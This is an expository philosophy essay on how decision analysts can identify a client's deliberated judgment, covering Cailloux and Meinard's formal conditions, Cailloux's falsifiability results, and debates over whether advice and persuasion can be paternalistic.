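The analyst can show the client two arguments and ask whether the first trumps the second. The client answers from his current perspective, so his answer shows only whether the first trumps the second in that perspective. But an argument is decisive only if nothing trumps it in any perspective. No number of answers can establish this, because the client would have to pass through every perspective he could ever have, and Cailloux and Meinard remark that someone who could do this would probably not need an analyst.

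The analyst therefore works with a model, which is a list of arguments for certain propositions together with replies to the objections the client might raise. A model is *valid* if the propositions it supports are exactly those in the client's deliberated judgment. It doesn't have to reproduce everything else he thinks. Cailloux and Meinard replace the unobservable question of whether the model is valid with three checks, and call a model that passes them *operationally valid*:

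1. For each argument the analyst uses to support a proposition, the client agrees that it does support it.
2. Whenever the client thinks that a counter-argument trumps one of these arguments, the analyst has a reply ready, and the client confirms that the reply trumps the counter-argument.
3. For every argument in favour of a proposition that the model does not support, the analyst has a counter-argument, and the client confirms that it trumps the argument.

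If the doctor's model supports only treatment A, she has to be able to answer the hospital argument. She also has to defeat every argument for treatment B to the patient's satisfaction. Both checks require only answers that a client can give.

Cailloux and Meinard then prove that if the client's way of reasoning meets certain conditions, the situation is *clear-cut*, meaning that every proposition in the topic is either justifiable or untenable. Under the same conditions, an operationally valid model exists, and every such model captures the deliberated judgment exactly.

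In a clear-cut situation, a proposition is either justifiable or untenable, so the analyst can establish one by ruling out the other. This is why the client's answers at single moments can settle what the client would think at every moment. If the client accepts a reply to every counter-argument against "I should take A", none of the counter-arguments is decisive, so the proposition is not untenable and must be justifiable. If, for each argument for "I should take B", the client agrees at least once that something trumps it, none of those arguments is decisive, so the proposition is not justifiable.

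### The four conditions

The conditions ensure that the situation is clear-cut. *Answerability* excludes changes of mind that no argument explains. If one argument trumps another in some perspectives but not in others, a further argument must trump the first at least once. The woman whose view of the hospital depends on how well she slept violates this condition, because no argument explains why the hospital matters less to her in the morning.

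*Closure under reinstatement* means that a client who accepts the parts of a defense also accepts the whole. If an objection trumps an argument, and a decisive reply always trumps the objection, then there must be an improved argument that does everything the original did, avoids that objection and is open to no new ones. The longer weather argument is an example. A client could fail to meet the condition because he loses track of a long argument, or because an elaborate defense makes him suspicious.

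*Bounded width* means that no argument has infinitely many counter-arguments. *Bounded length* means there is no infinite chain in which each argument trumps the next, which also excludes cycles.

The proof combines these conditions. Since no chain goes on forever, the analyst can trace the objections back to arguments that nothing trumps. If an argument has five objections and a decisive reply to each, the analyst adds one reply at a time. Reinstatement guarantees that each addition produces an improved argument with fewer objections. After at most five steps none remain, and the last version is decisive. With infinitely many objections, this procedure might never end.

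### The politician and the biodiversity budget

Cailloux and Meinard test their conditions on an invented politician who is deciding, before an election, whether to promise a reform that would put biodiversity above foreign relations in the state budget. In a survey that Meinard and two colleagues published in 2017, the public ranked biodiversity below retirement schemes and public transport, but above foreign relations, security and culture. The politician's analyst argues from this survey that the reform would win votes, because the survey was large and its designers intended it to track the preferences people express in popular votes.

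The analyst finds two objections in the research literature, and a reply to each. The first objection is that the survey's measure is very rough compared with standard economic methods such as contingent valuation, in which researchers typically ask people how much they would pay for something. The reply is that people don't make everyday decisions about biodiversity, so their preferences are rough too, and a precise figure would be misleading. The second objection is that biodiversity is too abstract for people to put a value on. The reply is that abstract ideas influence many people when they decide.

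The analyst adds three longer arguments that build the replies into the original, which brings the total from five to eight. He asks the politician whether the survey supports the promise, whether each objection trumps the argument from the survey, and whether each reply trumps its objection. If her answers match his model, he can conclude by the theorem that the promise belongs to her deliberated judgment.

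The theorem applies to all the arguments that bear on the topic, but the analyst has checked only eight. He has to assume that no other argument trumps any of the eight. That is almost certainly false, because a slight rewording of the complaint about roughness would also trump the argument from the survey. Bounded length is just as doubtful, because some possible arguments are so ambiguous that they could confuse the politician into saying that one trumps a second, the second trumps a third and the third trumps the first. Cailloux and Meinard call their conditions "quite heroic" and don't expect real decisions to meet them.

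### A clear and covering set

They therefore weaken the conditions so that they apply mainly to a limited set of arguments, which has to be "clear and covering". A set is covering if the client needs no argument from outside it. An outside argument is unnecessary if an argument in the set trumps it, or if arguments in the set already do its work by supporting the same propositions and trumping the same arguments within the set. (The arguments in the set that do this must not themselves fall to a decisive argument in the set.)

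A set is clear if it satisfies answerability, closure under reinstatement and milder limits on width and length. An argument may now have infinitely many objections, as long as a fixed number of replies can deal with all of them. For example, a thousand rewordings of the complaint about roughness are allowed if the same reply trumps them all. Confusing arguments may also trump each other in circles outside the set, provided these circles don't keep leading back into it.

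With such a set, Cailloux and Meinard prove the same three results. The politician's analyst no longer has to worry about rewordings, but still has to worry about new considerations. Suppose a war breaks out in a neighbouring country, and the politician thinks that voters now care more about foreign relations than they did when they answered the survey. None of the eight arguments trumps this argument or can replace it, so the set was not covering.

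The analyst can't check directly that a set is covering, because he would have to compare it with arguments he hasn't thought of. A theorem in an appendix to the 2019 paper implies that a clear and covering set exists if and only if the situation is clear-cut. Anyone who assumes that such a set exists is therefore making the strong assumption that the client's own standards settle every proposition in the topic. An analyst can use the theory to find a settled judgment when there is one, but whether people usually have one is an empirical question.

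If no such set exists, the analyst loses the guarantee but can still look for decisive arguments one by one, or use another method of decision aiding. Cailloux and Meinard say that their approach doesn't suit every case. When it does apply, the analyst doesn't have to test the model again if someone discovers new arguments after the advice, as long as the old set is still clear and covering with the new ones included.

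### Axioms, hypotheses or rules

Cailloux and Meinard offer three ways to understand the conditions. Read as axioms, they state minimal properties of arguments and of the client's reasoning, and the analyst assumes that the eight arguments about biodiversity have them. Read as empirical hypotheses, they need evidence, such as a study in which the overwhelming majority of people reason about these eight arguments in the required way. Read as rules, they are commitments, so the analyst explains them to the politician and asks whether she will follow them, for example by promising not to change her mind just because her mood has changed.

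They find some pairings more natural than others but leave all the combinations open. Closure under reinstatement looks like an axiom, answerability is easy to turn into a rule, and the limits on width and length look like hypotheses.

The choice also affects non-paternalism. An analyst who treats reinstatement as an axiom comes close to imposing a standard of reasoning that the client may never have accepted, even if she is free to want whatever she likes. Treating it as an empirical claim avoids this, but what is true of most people may be false of her. Rules that she has agreed to fit best with the demand that the judgment be her own, because their authority comes from her agreement. Meinard and Cailloux's later work on how analyst and client can adopt a norm together also supports this approach. However, the client may regret her agreement halfway through, and Cailloux and Meinard accept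 that the process then fails.

### When the order of the arguments changes the answer

In the 2019 framework, clients judge whether one argument makes another ineffective. Everything else that might influence them, including the order in which they hear the arguments, is part of their perspectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which even professional philosophers gave different answers depending on the order and framing of the cases. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. If clients respond the same way, an analyst could steer them by choosing which argument to present last.

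In his talk slides *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences*, Cailloux (2023) makes the order of the arguments explicit. He drops the questions about trumping and observes only what people choose after hearing a particular sequence of arguments. In his example, a group of teachers is considering the flipped classroom, in which students study the material at home and use class time to work with it. Of the fifty arguments about it, two are enough to illustrate the idea. One might be a study in which students neglected the preparation, and the other a study in which exam results improved (the contents are invented, but the reactions are Cailloux's).

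| Studies heard, in order | Alexis chooses | Olivier chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flipped | – |
| Preparation | Classical | – |
| Exams | Flipped | – |
| Preparation, then exams | Flipped | **Flipped** |
| Exams, then preparation | Flipped | **Classical** |

In the last two rows, Olivier hears the same two studies but reaches opposite conclusions, each time agreeing with the study he heard last. His choice after hearing both therefore can't count as his considered view.

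Cailloux therefore revises the definition so that an argument is decisive for an option if the person chooses that option whenever the argument is the last or second-to-last one they have heard, whatever came before. In other words, the argument persuades them when they have just heard it, and no single reply changes their mind. Neither study is decisive for Olivier. The exam study may be decisive for Alexis, if he reacts to it the same way in all other sequences. A person's *deliberated preference* is the option for which they have a decisive argument. If Olivier has no decisive argument among the other 48 either, he has no deliberated preference.

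Under this definition, nobody can have two incompatible deliberated preferences. If one argument were decisive for the flipped classroom and another for the classical one, a teacher who heard them one after the other would have to choose both, which is impossible. The man with two equally credible forecasts could no longer have both propositions in his judgment. Because "no preference" is now a separate option, he would need a decisive argument for being undecided to have a deliberated preference at all.

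Because of the limit to the last two places, two further arguments in a row may change a teacher's mind even though the earlier argument was decisive, and the analyst would have to repeat that argument to change it back. Someone who wants a deliberated judgment to be stable might ask for a stronger condition.

### Why such theories can be refuted but not verified

An analyst can't make people forget what they have heard. Once Alexis knows the exam study, nobody can find out how he would have reacted to the preparation study alone. For each person, the analyst observes only one sequence, which starts with no arguments and grows by one at a time. Other teachers can hear other sequences, but the analyst can learn about Alexis from them only with a theory that connects one person's reactions to another's.

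Cailloux calls a theory *indicative* if some observations of a person, together with the theory, narrow down what that person's deliberated preference can be. An example is "anyone who chooses the flipped classroom after the preparation study and then the exam study has a deliberated preference for it". Analysts want this kind of theory because they can use it to infer a client's deliberated preference from a short conversation.

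He then states that when there are at least two arguments, no indicative theory is verifiable, meaning that no possible set of observations would be enough to deduce that it is true. A deliberated preference depends on how someone would react to every sequence that contains the decisive argument near its end. The analyst sees only a few of these reactions, and the rest could always turn out differently.

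As worded on the slides, the example theory would be true by default if every teacher in a small group rejected the flipped classroom after those two studies, because it would apply to nobody. Verifying it this way is useless to an analyst because it gives no information about any of the teachers.

Cailloux therefore turns to falsification, as scientists do with general laws that they can't verify. A theory is *falsifiable* in his sense if, whenever it is false, some possible observation would reveal this. "Every teacher chooses the flipped classroom after hearing the preparation study" is falsifiable, because one teacher who doesn't would refute it. An analyst couldn't refute "Olivier would choose it after the preparation study alone or after the exam study alone" even if it were false, because that would require seeing him reject it in both situations, and he can only be in one of them.

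Useful theories are harder to refute than these. To refute the example of an indicative theory, the analyst needs a teacher who chooses the flipped classroom after hearing the two studies but has no decisive argument for it. Each time she then rejects the flipped classroom, she shows that the last two arguments she heard are not decisive for it, so with fifty arguments the analyst needs at least 25 rejections from the same teacher. The reactions that would refute the theory may also occur in sequences of arguments that she can no longer go through. In 2023 Cailloux listed as an open question whether people's reactions could be such that no true theory is both indicative and falsifiable.

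He hopes to separate what an analyst has to choose from what an analyst can discover. Which arguments to present, and how, are normative choices, while which arguments convince people is an empirical question. Some disagreements about what to advise could then become questions for research. Choosing the arguments still gives the analyst considerable power, because a preference that is stable against fifty arguments may change after the fifty-first.

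In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Studying deliberated preferences*, Cailloux applies the idea to citizens' assemblies, whose organisers have no systematic criteria for when participants have deliberated enough. He again says that falsification is needed because so little is observable, and announces possibility and impossibility results. The list of latest publications on his *Curriculum vitae* page at LAMSADE, his laboratory in Paris, runs to 2025 but includes no journal article on the new version and no trial in which an analyst used either version with real clients. Nobody appears to have carried out the systematic confrontation with counter-arguments that Cailloux and Meinard proposed in 2019.

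## What paternalism is and whether advice can be paternalistic

An analyst who follows Cailloux and Meinard's procedure presents arguments that the client may not have asked for, and has a reply ready when the client objects. The client could find this overbearing, even though the purpose is to find out what he himself thinks. Whether it is paternalistic depends on how paternalism is defined, and philosophers disagree about whether advice can be paternalistic at all.

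Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy without his consent and only because she believes it will be good for him. Dworkin's clear cases include non-physical interference, such as lying to someone or withholding information he has a right to have.

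### The analyst whom the client has hired

Ordinary advice doesn't meet this definition. Suppose the pianist asks his doctor to compare the two treatments, and she explains them and recommends B. She hasn't interfered with anything, and he has agreed to listen. Dworkin holds that any sensible view has to distinguish good done at someone's request from good "thrust upon them against their will".

Some economists use the word "paternalism" much more broadly. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, quotes Richard Thaler, who counts even giving accurate directions to someone who asks the way to the subway as paternalism. By that definition, all decision aiding would be paternalistic. Hausman objects that such a broad definition makes it a mystery why paternalism would bother anyone.

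Asking for advice does not mean consenting to everything the adviser does, however. Suppose the doctor doesn't tell the pianist that the treatment can numb his fingers, because she fears he would then turn down the option that gives him the longest life. He never agreed to her hiding this from him. He hasn't refused, since he doesn't know, but Dworkin's definition requires only that consent is missing. Her silence therefore meets all three conditions, even though he came to her for help.

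Because the condition about motive includes the word "only", the doctor's act no longer fits the definition if she also keeps quiet because she is running late. Dworkin himself wonders whether the condition is too strong. Hausman mentions a possible test, which is whether she would have done the same without the other reasons. By this test, her act counts as paternalistic if she would have hidden the numbness even when she wasn't running late.

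The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman are less interested in whether an intervention counts as paternalistic than in what makes it troubling. According to *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, they ask, among other things, whether the person invited the intervention and whether the helper has competitors. A company that dislikes its consultant's methods can hire another consultant, but a patient who invited advice just as freely may have only one specialist within reach.

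### Hard and soft, means and ends

Philosophers also distinguish views about when paternalism is justified. A *soft* paternalist would interfere only to make sure that someone is acting voluntarily and knows what he is doing. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he wants to. A *hard* paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. In the pianist's case, a doctor who delays booking treatment A until she has told him about the numbness acts as a soft paternalist would. A doctor who still refuses after he understands, because she thinks he is making a mistake, goes further than soft paternalism allows.

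Many people seem to make a similar distinction. The experiments in *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) let some participants intervene in other people's choices, which involved a lottery. The potential interveners always knew the odds, but the choosers' knowledge of them varied. When the choosers were fully informed, intervention rates fell by more than 60 percent. Those who intervened tended to impose the option they preferred themselves. So even someone who intervenes because a chooser is uninformed may substitute their own preferences for the chooser's, as well as their own information.

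A second distinction concerns what the interferer thinks the person has got wrong. Paternalism about *means* corrects how people pursue their own goals. Dworkin's example is forcing someone who prefers safety to convenience to wear a seatbelt. Paternalism about *ends* overrides people's goals, as when the state makes a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he would rather feel the wind in his hair. If the pianist wants above all to keep playing and picks A because he has confused the two leaflets, he is mistaken about means. But if he understands both treatments and would give up six months of life for his music, a doctor who overrules him is being paternalistic about ends.

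### Paternalism without coercion

In 2000 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin offered an account of paternalism. In the version Hausman quotes, one person acts paternalistically towards another if four conditions hold: she aims to affect him or his legitimate sphere of action, she substitutes her judgment or agency for his, she does so in a matter that concerns his interests or is legitimately his to control, and she does so because she regards her judgment or agency as in some respect superior. This account requires neither coercion nor a wish to benefit him.

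Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, retells two of Shiffrin's cases. In one, a woman refuses to help a man with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies too much on others and should learn to work alone. She forces nothing on him, but Shiffrin considers it paternalistic if she simply refuses. It would not be paternalistic if she told him her reasons and persuaded him. In the other case, someone is asking a question at a talk when an excited colleague interrupts and makes his point for him, more eloquently than he could. She may care only about the quality of the discussion, but she has taken over a point that was his to make.

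Hausman agrees that the core of paternalism is substituting one's own judgment for another person's, but he keeps the traditional condition that the action must aim at that person's benefit. His narrower definition would exclude the interruption at the talk but still include the carpentry refusal.

Clients usually hire an analyst because they consider her judgment superior in some respect, so Shiffrin's last condition does little to separate good advice from bad. Whether the analyst substitutes her judgment for the client's matters more. In *Identity Threat*, a text on the website of the London School of Economics, Tina steers Ursula's choice of where to study because she thinks she is the better judge. Ursula may well agree that Tina is better at such choices, but she is unlikely to agree that this entitles Tina to guide hers. Similarly, a client can admire an analyst's command of the methods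 and still expect to set the weights himself.

Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), defines paternalism by the attitude behind it. On his account, someone acts paternalistically if she tries to promote another person's good in a particular decision and is motivated by a negative judgment about his ability to make that decision well, assuming he has the relevant information. This assumption is useful for decision aiding because it distinguishes a doctor who tells the pianist about the numbness, which he hasn't heard about, from one who leaves out the survival figures because she thinks he "wouldn't cope with statistics". Only the second has made a negative judgment about his abilities. But the definition seems too broad because it has no condition about consent. Taken literally, it also covers an analyst who takes on a client because both of them think he can't work the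 decision out alone.

### How non-paternalism in decision aiding differs

The ban on outside standards comes closest to Shiffrin's account. Both are about whose judgment controls the decision, and an analyst can break the ban, or be paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense, without coercing anyone. However, Shiffrin's paternalist believes that she knows or acts better than the other person, and Quong's has a low opinion of the other person's abilities. Someone who applies an outside standard may believe neither. A programmer may rank treatments by survival only because the hospital had survival data. The Botanical Conservatory's rules for valuing natural areas exist to protect plants, and imply no view about how well the local administration would decide.

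Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes kinds of paternalism by the standard the interferer uses to judge that a person is mistaken. When a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion and a doctor gives it to him anyway because society thinks his religious belief is wrong, the standard comes from outside the patient's own point of view. In a contrasting case, a riding accident has paralysed Mr. R. from the neck down, and a few days later he tells his wife that he wants his ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier, he had considered exactly this kind of accident and told her that he would never prefer death to life. An intern wants to refuse his request on the grounds that the trauma has distorted his values. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism because the standard comes from the values Mr. R. himself held before the accident.

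He thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, but it is still paternalism. An analyst could therefore avoid every outside standard and still override the client, in the name of what he would think after hearing all the arguments. The pianist's doctor can illustrate the combinations:

| What the doctor does | Outside standard? | Paternalism by Dworkin's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the numbness so that he takes the treatment with the longest survival | Yes | Yes |
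| Hides treatment A because the hospital wants to save money | Yes | No, since she isn't acting for his good |
| Hides treatment A because she is sure he would reject it on reflection, for the sake of his playing | No, if she is right about him | Yes |
| Explains both, recommends B by his own weights and books the one he picks | No | No |

The second row shows why "non-paternalism" is a slightly misleading name. The pianist has as much reason to complain about a hidden cost ranking as about a hidden survival ranking, but only the survival ranking is an attempt to do him good. The third row shows that banning outside standards isn't enough to protect a client. Cailloux and Meinard's checks help because they require the client to confirm what the analyst attributes to him, and he can't confirm anything about a treatment he has never heard of.

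### Tsai's case against some good reasons

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), George Tsai argued that even giving someone reasons can be a form of paternalism. His main example is Claire, who has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father Peter is convinced that she should study law, doubts that she will consider everything she ought to, and isn't open to changing his mind. Although she has another month to decide, he presents her right away with income statistics, job prospects and reports on how each profession treats women.

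Peter gives Claire only relevant information, and it might be rational for her to follow it. Tsai nevertheless considers his behaviour paternalistic because three conditions hold together. Peter acts because he distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh the evidence for her own good. He conveys this distrust to her, largely through his timing. And he intrudes on her thinking, so she can no longer work through the reasons by herself in the way that would make the decision fully her own.

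The last condition depends on separating the force of the reasons from the pressure of someone giving them. Tsai, quoted in McKenna's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (2025), argues that badly timed reasons make it harder to engage directly with what makes an option worth choosing. Claire, for example, wanted to think about law and philosophy, but now she also has to think about her father. McKenna agrees and adds a medical case. Craig's doctor strongly favours an assistive device for Craig's chronic condition and explains its advantages at length. Because the doctor doesn't have the condition himself, he can say little about the inconvenience or how the device would fit into Craig's life. He also decides which treatments Craig can get. McKenna concludes that the doctor disrespects Craig's autonomy even if all the arguments are good.

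Critics have accepted much of this but disputed the explanation. Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees that persuading someone with reasons can be objectionable, but says this is because it goes against her will, not because it undermines the value of her life, which he takes to be Tsai's view. Bondy (2024) argues that if such persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is paternalistic about knowledge, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve it.

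Galley objects that Peter's case is convincing because of details that persuasion doesn't require. Peter could have pointed out one article Claire had missed, waited a week, and let her argue back. He would still have distrusted her a little, conveyed that distrust, and affected her thinking. Galley sees nothing wrong with that, because people only try to persuade someone who they think has missed something. He concludes that each of Tsai's conditions comes in degrees.

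This weakens Tsai's conditions as a test, but not his main thesis, which is only that giving reasons *can* be paternalistic. Tsai's and Harter's views differ in practice. If a client asks for arguments and the analyst gives him forty in an afternoon, Tsai can object that the client no longer has room to think. On Harter's view, it matters whether giving him so many was contrary to what he wanted. If the client instead says "stop" and the analyst adds one short, useful argument, Harter's objection is stronger than Tsai's.

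### Counter-arguments the client did not ask for

Tsai's conditions fit part of what Cailloux and Meinard ask of an analyst. The analyst suspects that the client's first answer overlooks something, conveys this suspicion by raising counter-arguments, and changes the course of the client's thinking. But unlike Peter, the analyst can fail, because his model doesn't pass the check if the client doesn't agree that a reply defeats the client's objection. An analyst who raises counter-arguments with every client also conveys less distrust of any one of them.

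The danger comes from requiring the analyst to have an answer to everything. A patient who keeps defending B to an analyst whose model supports A will hear a rebuttal each time he speaks, and may end up agreeing because he is tired. His agreement would then pass the check even though it isn't his considered view.

In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey (2025) discuss whether people should get consent before they argue. They first observe that people can't simply choose their beliefs. Once someone has understood an argument, he has little control over its effect on him. He can steer his beliefs only indirectly, for instance by deciding what to read and whom to listen to, and an uninvited argument takes this decision away from him.

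They still reject a general duty to ask permission. Stories, opinions and other kinds of communication also influence beliefs, and so does the request for consent: the pianist learns from the question "May I give you an argument against treatment A?" that there is one. If influencing beliefs required permission, asking for permission would require it too, and nobody could say anything. Unlike a story, an open argument also comes with a kind of warning, because a speaker who presents something as a reason invites the listener to check whether it is a good one.

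The warning fails in some situations, and two of them are common in decision aiding. A person who is afraid or distraught may be unable to examine an argument critically. Some arguments are also what Stevens and Casey call momentous, meaning they bear directly on a person's identity, central projects or view of the world. The argument that six months of life are worth more than a career at the piano is momentous for the pianist, unlike the argument that pumpkins take up too much of the bed, which is mundane for nearly every gardener. Since the pianist is probably frightened as well, his doctor should ask him before making that argument.

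Stevens and Casey hold that the speaker should normally stop when the listener asks her to, because he knows better than she does what is momentous to him and whether he can think clearly today. This limits the search for deliberated judgment. If the pianist refuses to hear any more about A, the doctor can't find out whether his preference would survive hearing it. She can respect the refusal, tell him that there are considerations he hasn't heard, and offer to come back to them. But she can't then present her recommendation as resting on his deliberated judgment.

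### Omissions, order and recommendations

Every analyst leaves out options. The man with the backyard, for example, heard about three vegetables out of hundreds. By Dworkin's definition, leaving out an option interferes with the client only if he had a right to know about it, and Dworkin concedes that having to answer this question makes the concept partly a moral one. A useful test is whether the client would accept the reason for the omission if he heard it. Most people would accept that an option was left out because it cost more than they said they could spend, but not because the analyst was afraid they would choose it. The second reason is also what makes an omission paternalistic.

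The order of arguments is different because one of them has to come first. Defenders of nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any, similarly argue that options always have to be presented in some way. So an analyst who puts the stronger argument last by accident has not interfered with anyone. But suppose she knows that Olivier, in Cailloux's example, sides with whichever study he heard last, and she ends with the exam results because she thinks the flipped classroom would be good for him. She has then substituted her judgment for his, even though all the evidence she gave him is sound. If she did it to sell him a course, she would be manipulating him but not acting paternalistically. She can avoid both by telling him that his answer changes with the order.

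An adviser can make a frank recommendation without replacing the other person's judgment. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a written principle asking AI models for "non-paternalistically helpful" advice. The model should give honest assessments even when they are unwelcome, point out any risks the person may have missed, and then respect the person's choice. By this standard, the doctor who softens her opinion to spare the pianist's feelings treats him as less than an adult. Galley adds a condition that concerns the manner of advice more than its content. An adviser who tells someone to stop arguing and just think about what she has said expects him to understand her reasons but leaves him no way to answer them. An adviser who also controls access to the treatment, like Craig's doctor, has to make it especially clear that the patient can say no.

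Refusing to recommend anything can itself be paternalistic, as Shiffrin's carpentry case shows. If an analyst has a view and keeps it to herself because the client "needs to learn to decide", she has made a decision about his good and hidden it from him. Galley extends the point to people who don't give reasons because they think the listener can't follow them. His example is a professor who has a lecture on vaccine misinformation ready but says nothing to a pregnant waitress who distrusts vaccines, because he considers her a lost cause. On Dworkin's definition this is hardly paternalism, since the professor isn't acting for her good, and it may be better to call it disrespect. A doctor who doesn't explain things to a patient because the patient seems too confused makes the same mistake, with more serious consequences.

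An analyst can also decline for reasons unrelated to the client's abilities, for example because she doesn't know enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, distinguishes several ways for an AI adviser to avoid taking over a decision. It can ask what matters most to the user, tell him that the decision is his, or say that it isn't comfortable deciding for him. These responses differ a good deal in how much they help. Asking the pianist what matters most to him helps him decide, while telling him that the decision is his only repeats what he already knew.

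### The client who says "you decide"

Suppose the pianist listens to everything and then says, "You decide." If the doctor chooses B, she has acted with his consent, so Dworkin's definition doesn't apply. Ursula resented Tina for assuming an authority that nobody had given her, but the pianist has given his doctor that authority. He hasn't yet told her how to use it. He may want her to choose as he would, giving the numb fingers a lot of weight, or as she would in his place. If she would take the extra six months herself, the two instructions lead to opposite choices, so she has to ask which he means.

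His consent may also be weaker than it sounds. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems that behave like people, warns that someone who has gradually handed over his judgment may be entirely satisfied. It recommends looking at how the decision came about: whether the person had real alternatives, acted for his own reasons, and could have disagreed. The pianist might say "you decide" because he trusts his doctor, or because she sighed when he asked about B for the third time.

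If the doctor refuses and sends him home to think, because people ought to make such decisions themselves, and she does this for his own good without giving her reason, she is in the position of the woman who wouldn't help with the carpentry. She would also be applying an outside standard, since he may reject "a patient should decide for himself" like any other criterion. In Cailloux and Meinard's terms, "I should leave this to my doctor" can be one of the propositions on which he wants to take a stance. An argument for it is that she knows the medicine better than he does and is less likely to panic, and an argument against it is that she has never had to earn a living with her hands. If he has considered this and still wants her to decide, making him fill in a table of weights would go against his own judgment.

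## The argument for non-paternalism, premise by premise

If the pianist has thought it over and wants his doctor to choose, she doesn't have to use the table of weights. But it isn't obvious why his judgment should govern her advice. Cailloux and Meinard answer this in scattered remarks and never list their premises. They complain that recommendations often seem imposed on clients, because analysts who use standard decision theory find it hard to explain what they recommend. They expect advice based on deliberated judgment to give the client "compelling reasons" to think that he decides better with help than without it. The following argument is reconstructed from these remarks, and Cailloux and Meinard might word some steps differently.

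1. The client asked for help in making up his own mind.
2. Advice gives him a reason to think that the aided decision is better only if it rests on considerations he accepts.
3. His shallow preferences are not enough, because arguments he would accept may overturn them.
4. An outside standard that he rejects after hearing the case for it gives him no such reason.

So the advice should rest on his deliberated judgment.

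The conclusion contains a "should" but none of the premises does, so the argument also assumes that advice *ought* to give the client a reason to think his decision is better. This assumption is easy to accept if he wanted help making up his own mind, but harder if he only wanted someone to solve his problem, so the argument depends heavily on the first premise.

The argument also works by elimination. It rules out the client's first answer and the standards he rejects, which leaves his deliberated judgment. But some clients don't have one. Olivier, who sides with whichever study he heard last, may have no considered view about the flipped classroom. If so, the argument still rules out those two bases for a recommendation but doesn't supply another.

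### What the client asked for

The strongest philosophical support for the first premise comes from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he compared a competent adult to a sovereign state. Even if a state governs itself badly and its neighbours might do better, they have no right to take over. Similarly, Feinberg held that a person has the right to decide about his own life even when he decides against his own interests. Since this right doesn't depend on choosing well, patients would still have it even if doctors were proven to pick better treatments.

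But sovereignty doesn't determine what an adviser should say. If the doctor recommends treatment A because patients live longest on it, and the pianist ignores her and takes B, he is as sovereign as before. Her mistake is that she told him which treatment keeps patients alive longest when he wanted to know which one he had most reason to take.

A second ground is responsibility, since the client usually has to live with the decision and defend it to other people. If the politician promises to put biodiversity above foreign relations, journalists will ask her why, and "my analyst's model ranked it first" won't satisfy them. She can answer them if the reasons behind the advice are also her own.

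But responsibility does not always call for deliberation. In *What does it mean to provide decision support to a responsible and competent expert?*, Richard and colleagues (2020) report that physicians do not accept decision support systems for customary cases. They propose giving physicians the patient data they need, when they need them, during the consultation, and think the same holds for other competent and responsible experts. For example, a doctor seeing a routine sore throat wants a test result, so an analyst who responds with counter-arguments has misunderstood her request.

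The gardener may not want to deliberate either, if he has ten minutes and only a packet of pumpkin seeds to plant. An analyst can work from his first answer, provided she tells him that she hasn't tested it. He then has less reason to trust the advice, but he may sensibly think that spending an afternoon on arguments would be worse than a poor harvest. This reply is weaker when the stakes are high and the client avoids the arguments out of fear.

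Some people cannot deliberate at all. If a patient is unconscious, someone else has asked for help, and the first premise is false of the patient. *Paternalistic Interventions* (Fernández Núñez, 2025) quotes a rule from Rawls for people whose reason or will has evidently failed. Under this rule, those who act for such a person should follow what they know of the person's "more permanent aims and preferences", or otherwise an account of primary goods, which are things that people need whatever else they want. Following the person's known aims and preferences stays close to their own judgment, while primary goods are an outside standard, used because nothing better is available.

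Some people are in between, generally able to deliberate but doing it badly at the moment. It can be difficult to establish what is wrong and how far it extends, which Fernández Núñez calls the "problem of diagnosis". He thinks a paternalistic intervention is justified only if the person's deliberation is flawed, and that not every flaw is serious enough. He also warns against calling human beings in general "vulnerable" without identifying the flaw, because this would justify far too many interventions. An analyst therefore can't take a client's odd conclusion by itself as evidence that the client can't think.

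### Reasons the client can recognise

The second premise is about what the client has reason to *think*, which may differ from what is true. Suppose lettuce would be best for the gardener's health, but he doesn't care about nutrition guidelines. An analyst who recommends lettuce because of a nutrition guideline may be right, but she has given him no reason to agree.

This doesn't mean he has to understand everything. A patient who can't read a survival curve may accept that his doctor can, and her expertise is then one of the considerations he accepts. Her expertise covers reading the curve, but not judging how much a month of life is worth to him.

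The premise would be impossible to satisfy if clients had to approve every step of the analysis. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate Decision Support?*, admit that analysts unavoidably make partly arbitrary choices in which the client has no say, because nobody asks him or he lacks the technical skills. They chose to write that analysts "manipulate" information because the word can mean both handling it and distorting it.

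On a weaker and more plausible reading of the premise, the client has to accept only the considerations that make a difference to the result. In the garden example, carrots win on the plain sum, but lettuce wins if ease of care counts double, so the analyst can't treat the weights as a technical detail. If carrots won under every set of weights the client could take seriously, he could leave the choice of weights to the analyst.

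A more basic objection to the premise comes from what Derek Parfit called objective list theories, according to which some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If this man asked an analyst which lawns to count next summer, she could rank them by his criteria, but an objective list theorist would say that the best advice is to seek friendship instead.

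The analyst is free to argue for friendship, and the man may realise that he has been lonely for years. If he hears her out and still prefers grass, his life may be going badly, as the theorist claims. That is consistent with the second premise, which is only that a theory he rejects gives him no reason to think he would do better to follow it.

The theorist can therefore accept all four premises and reject the unstated premise that advice ought to give the client a reason he can recognise. She then has to explain what the advice is for. The grass-counter will make the decision himself, so a recommendation he doesn't believe will normally change nothing, unless the analyst tricks him or has power over him. The objection is more convincing about what parents or governments may do than about advice.

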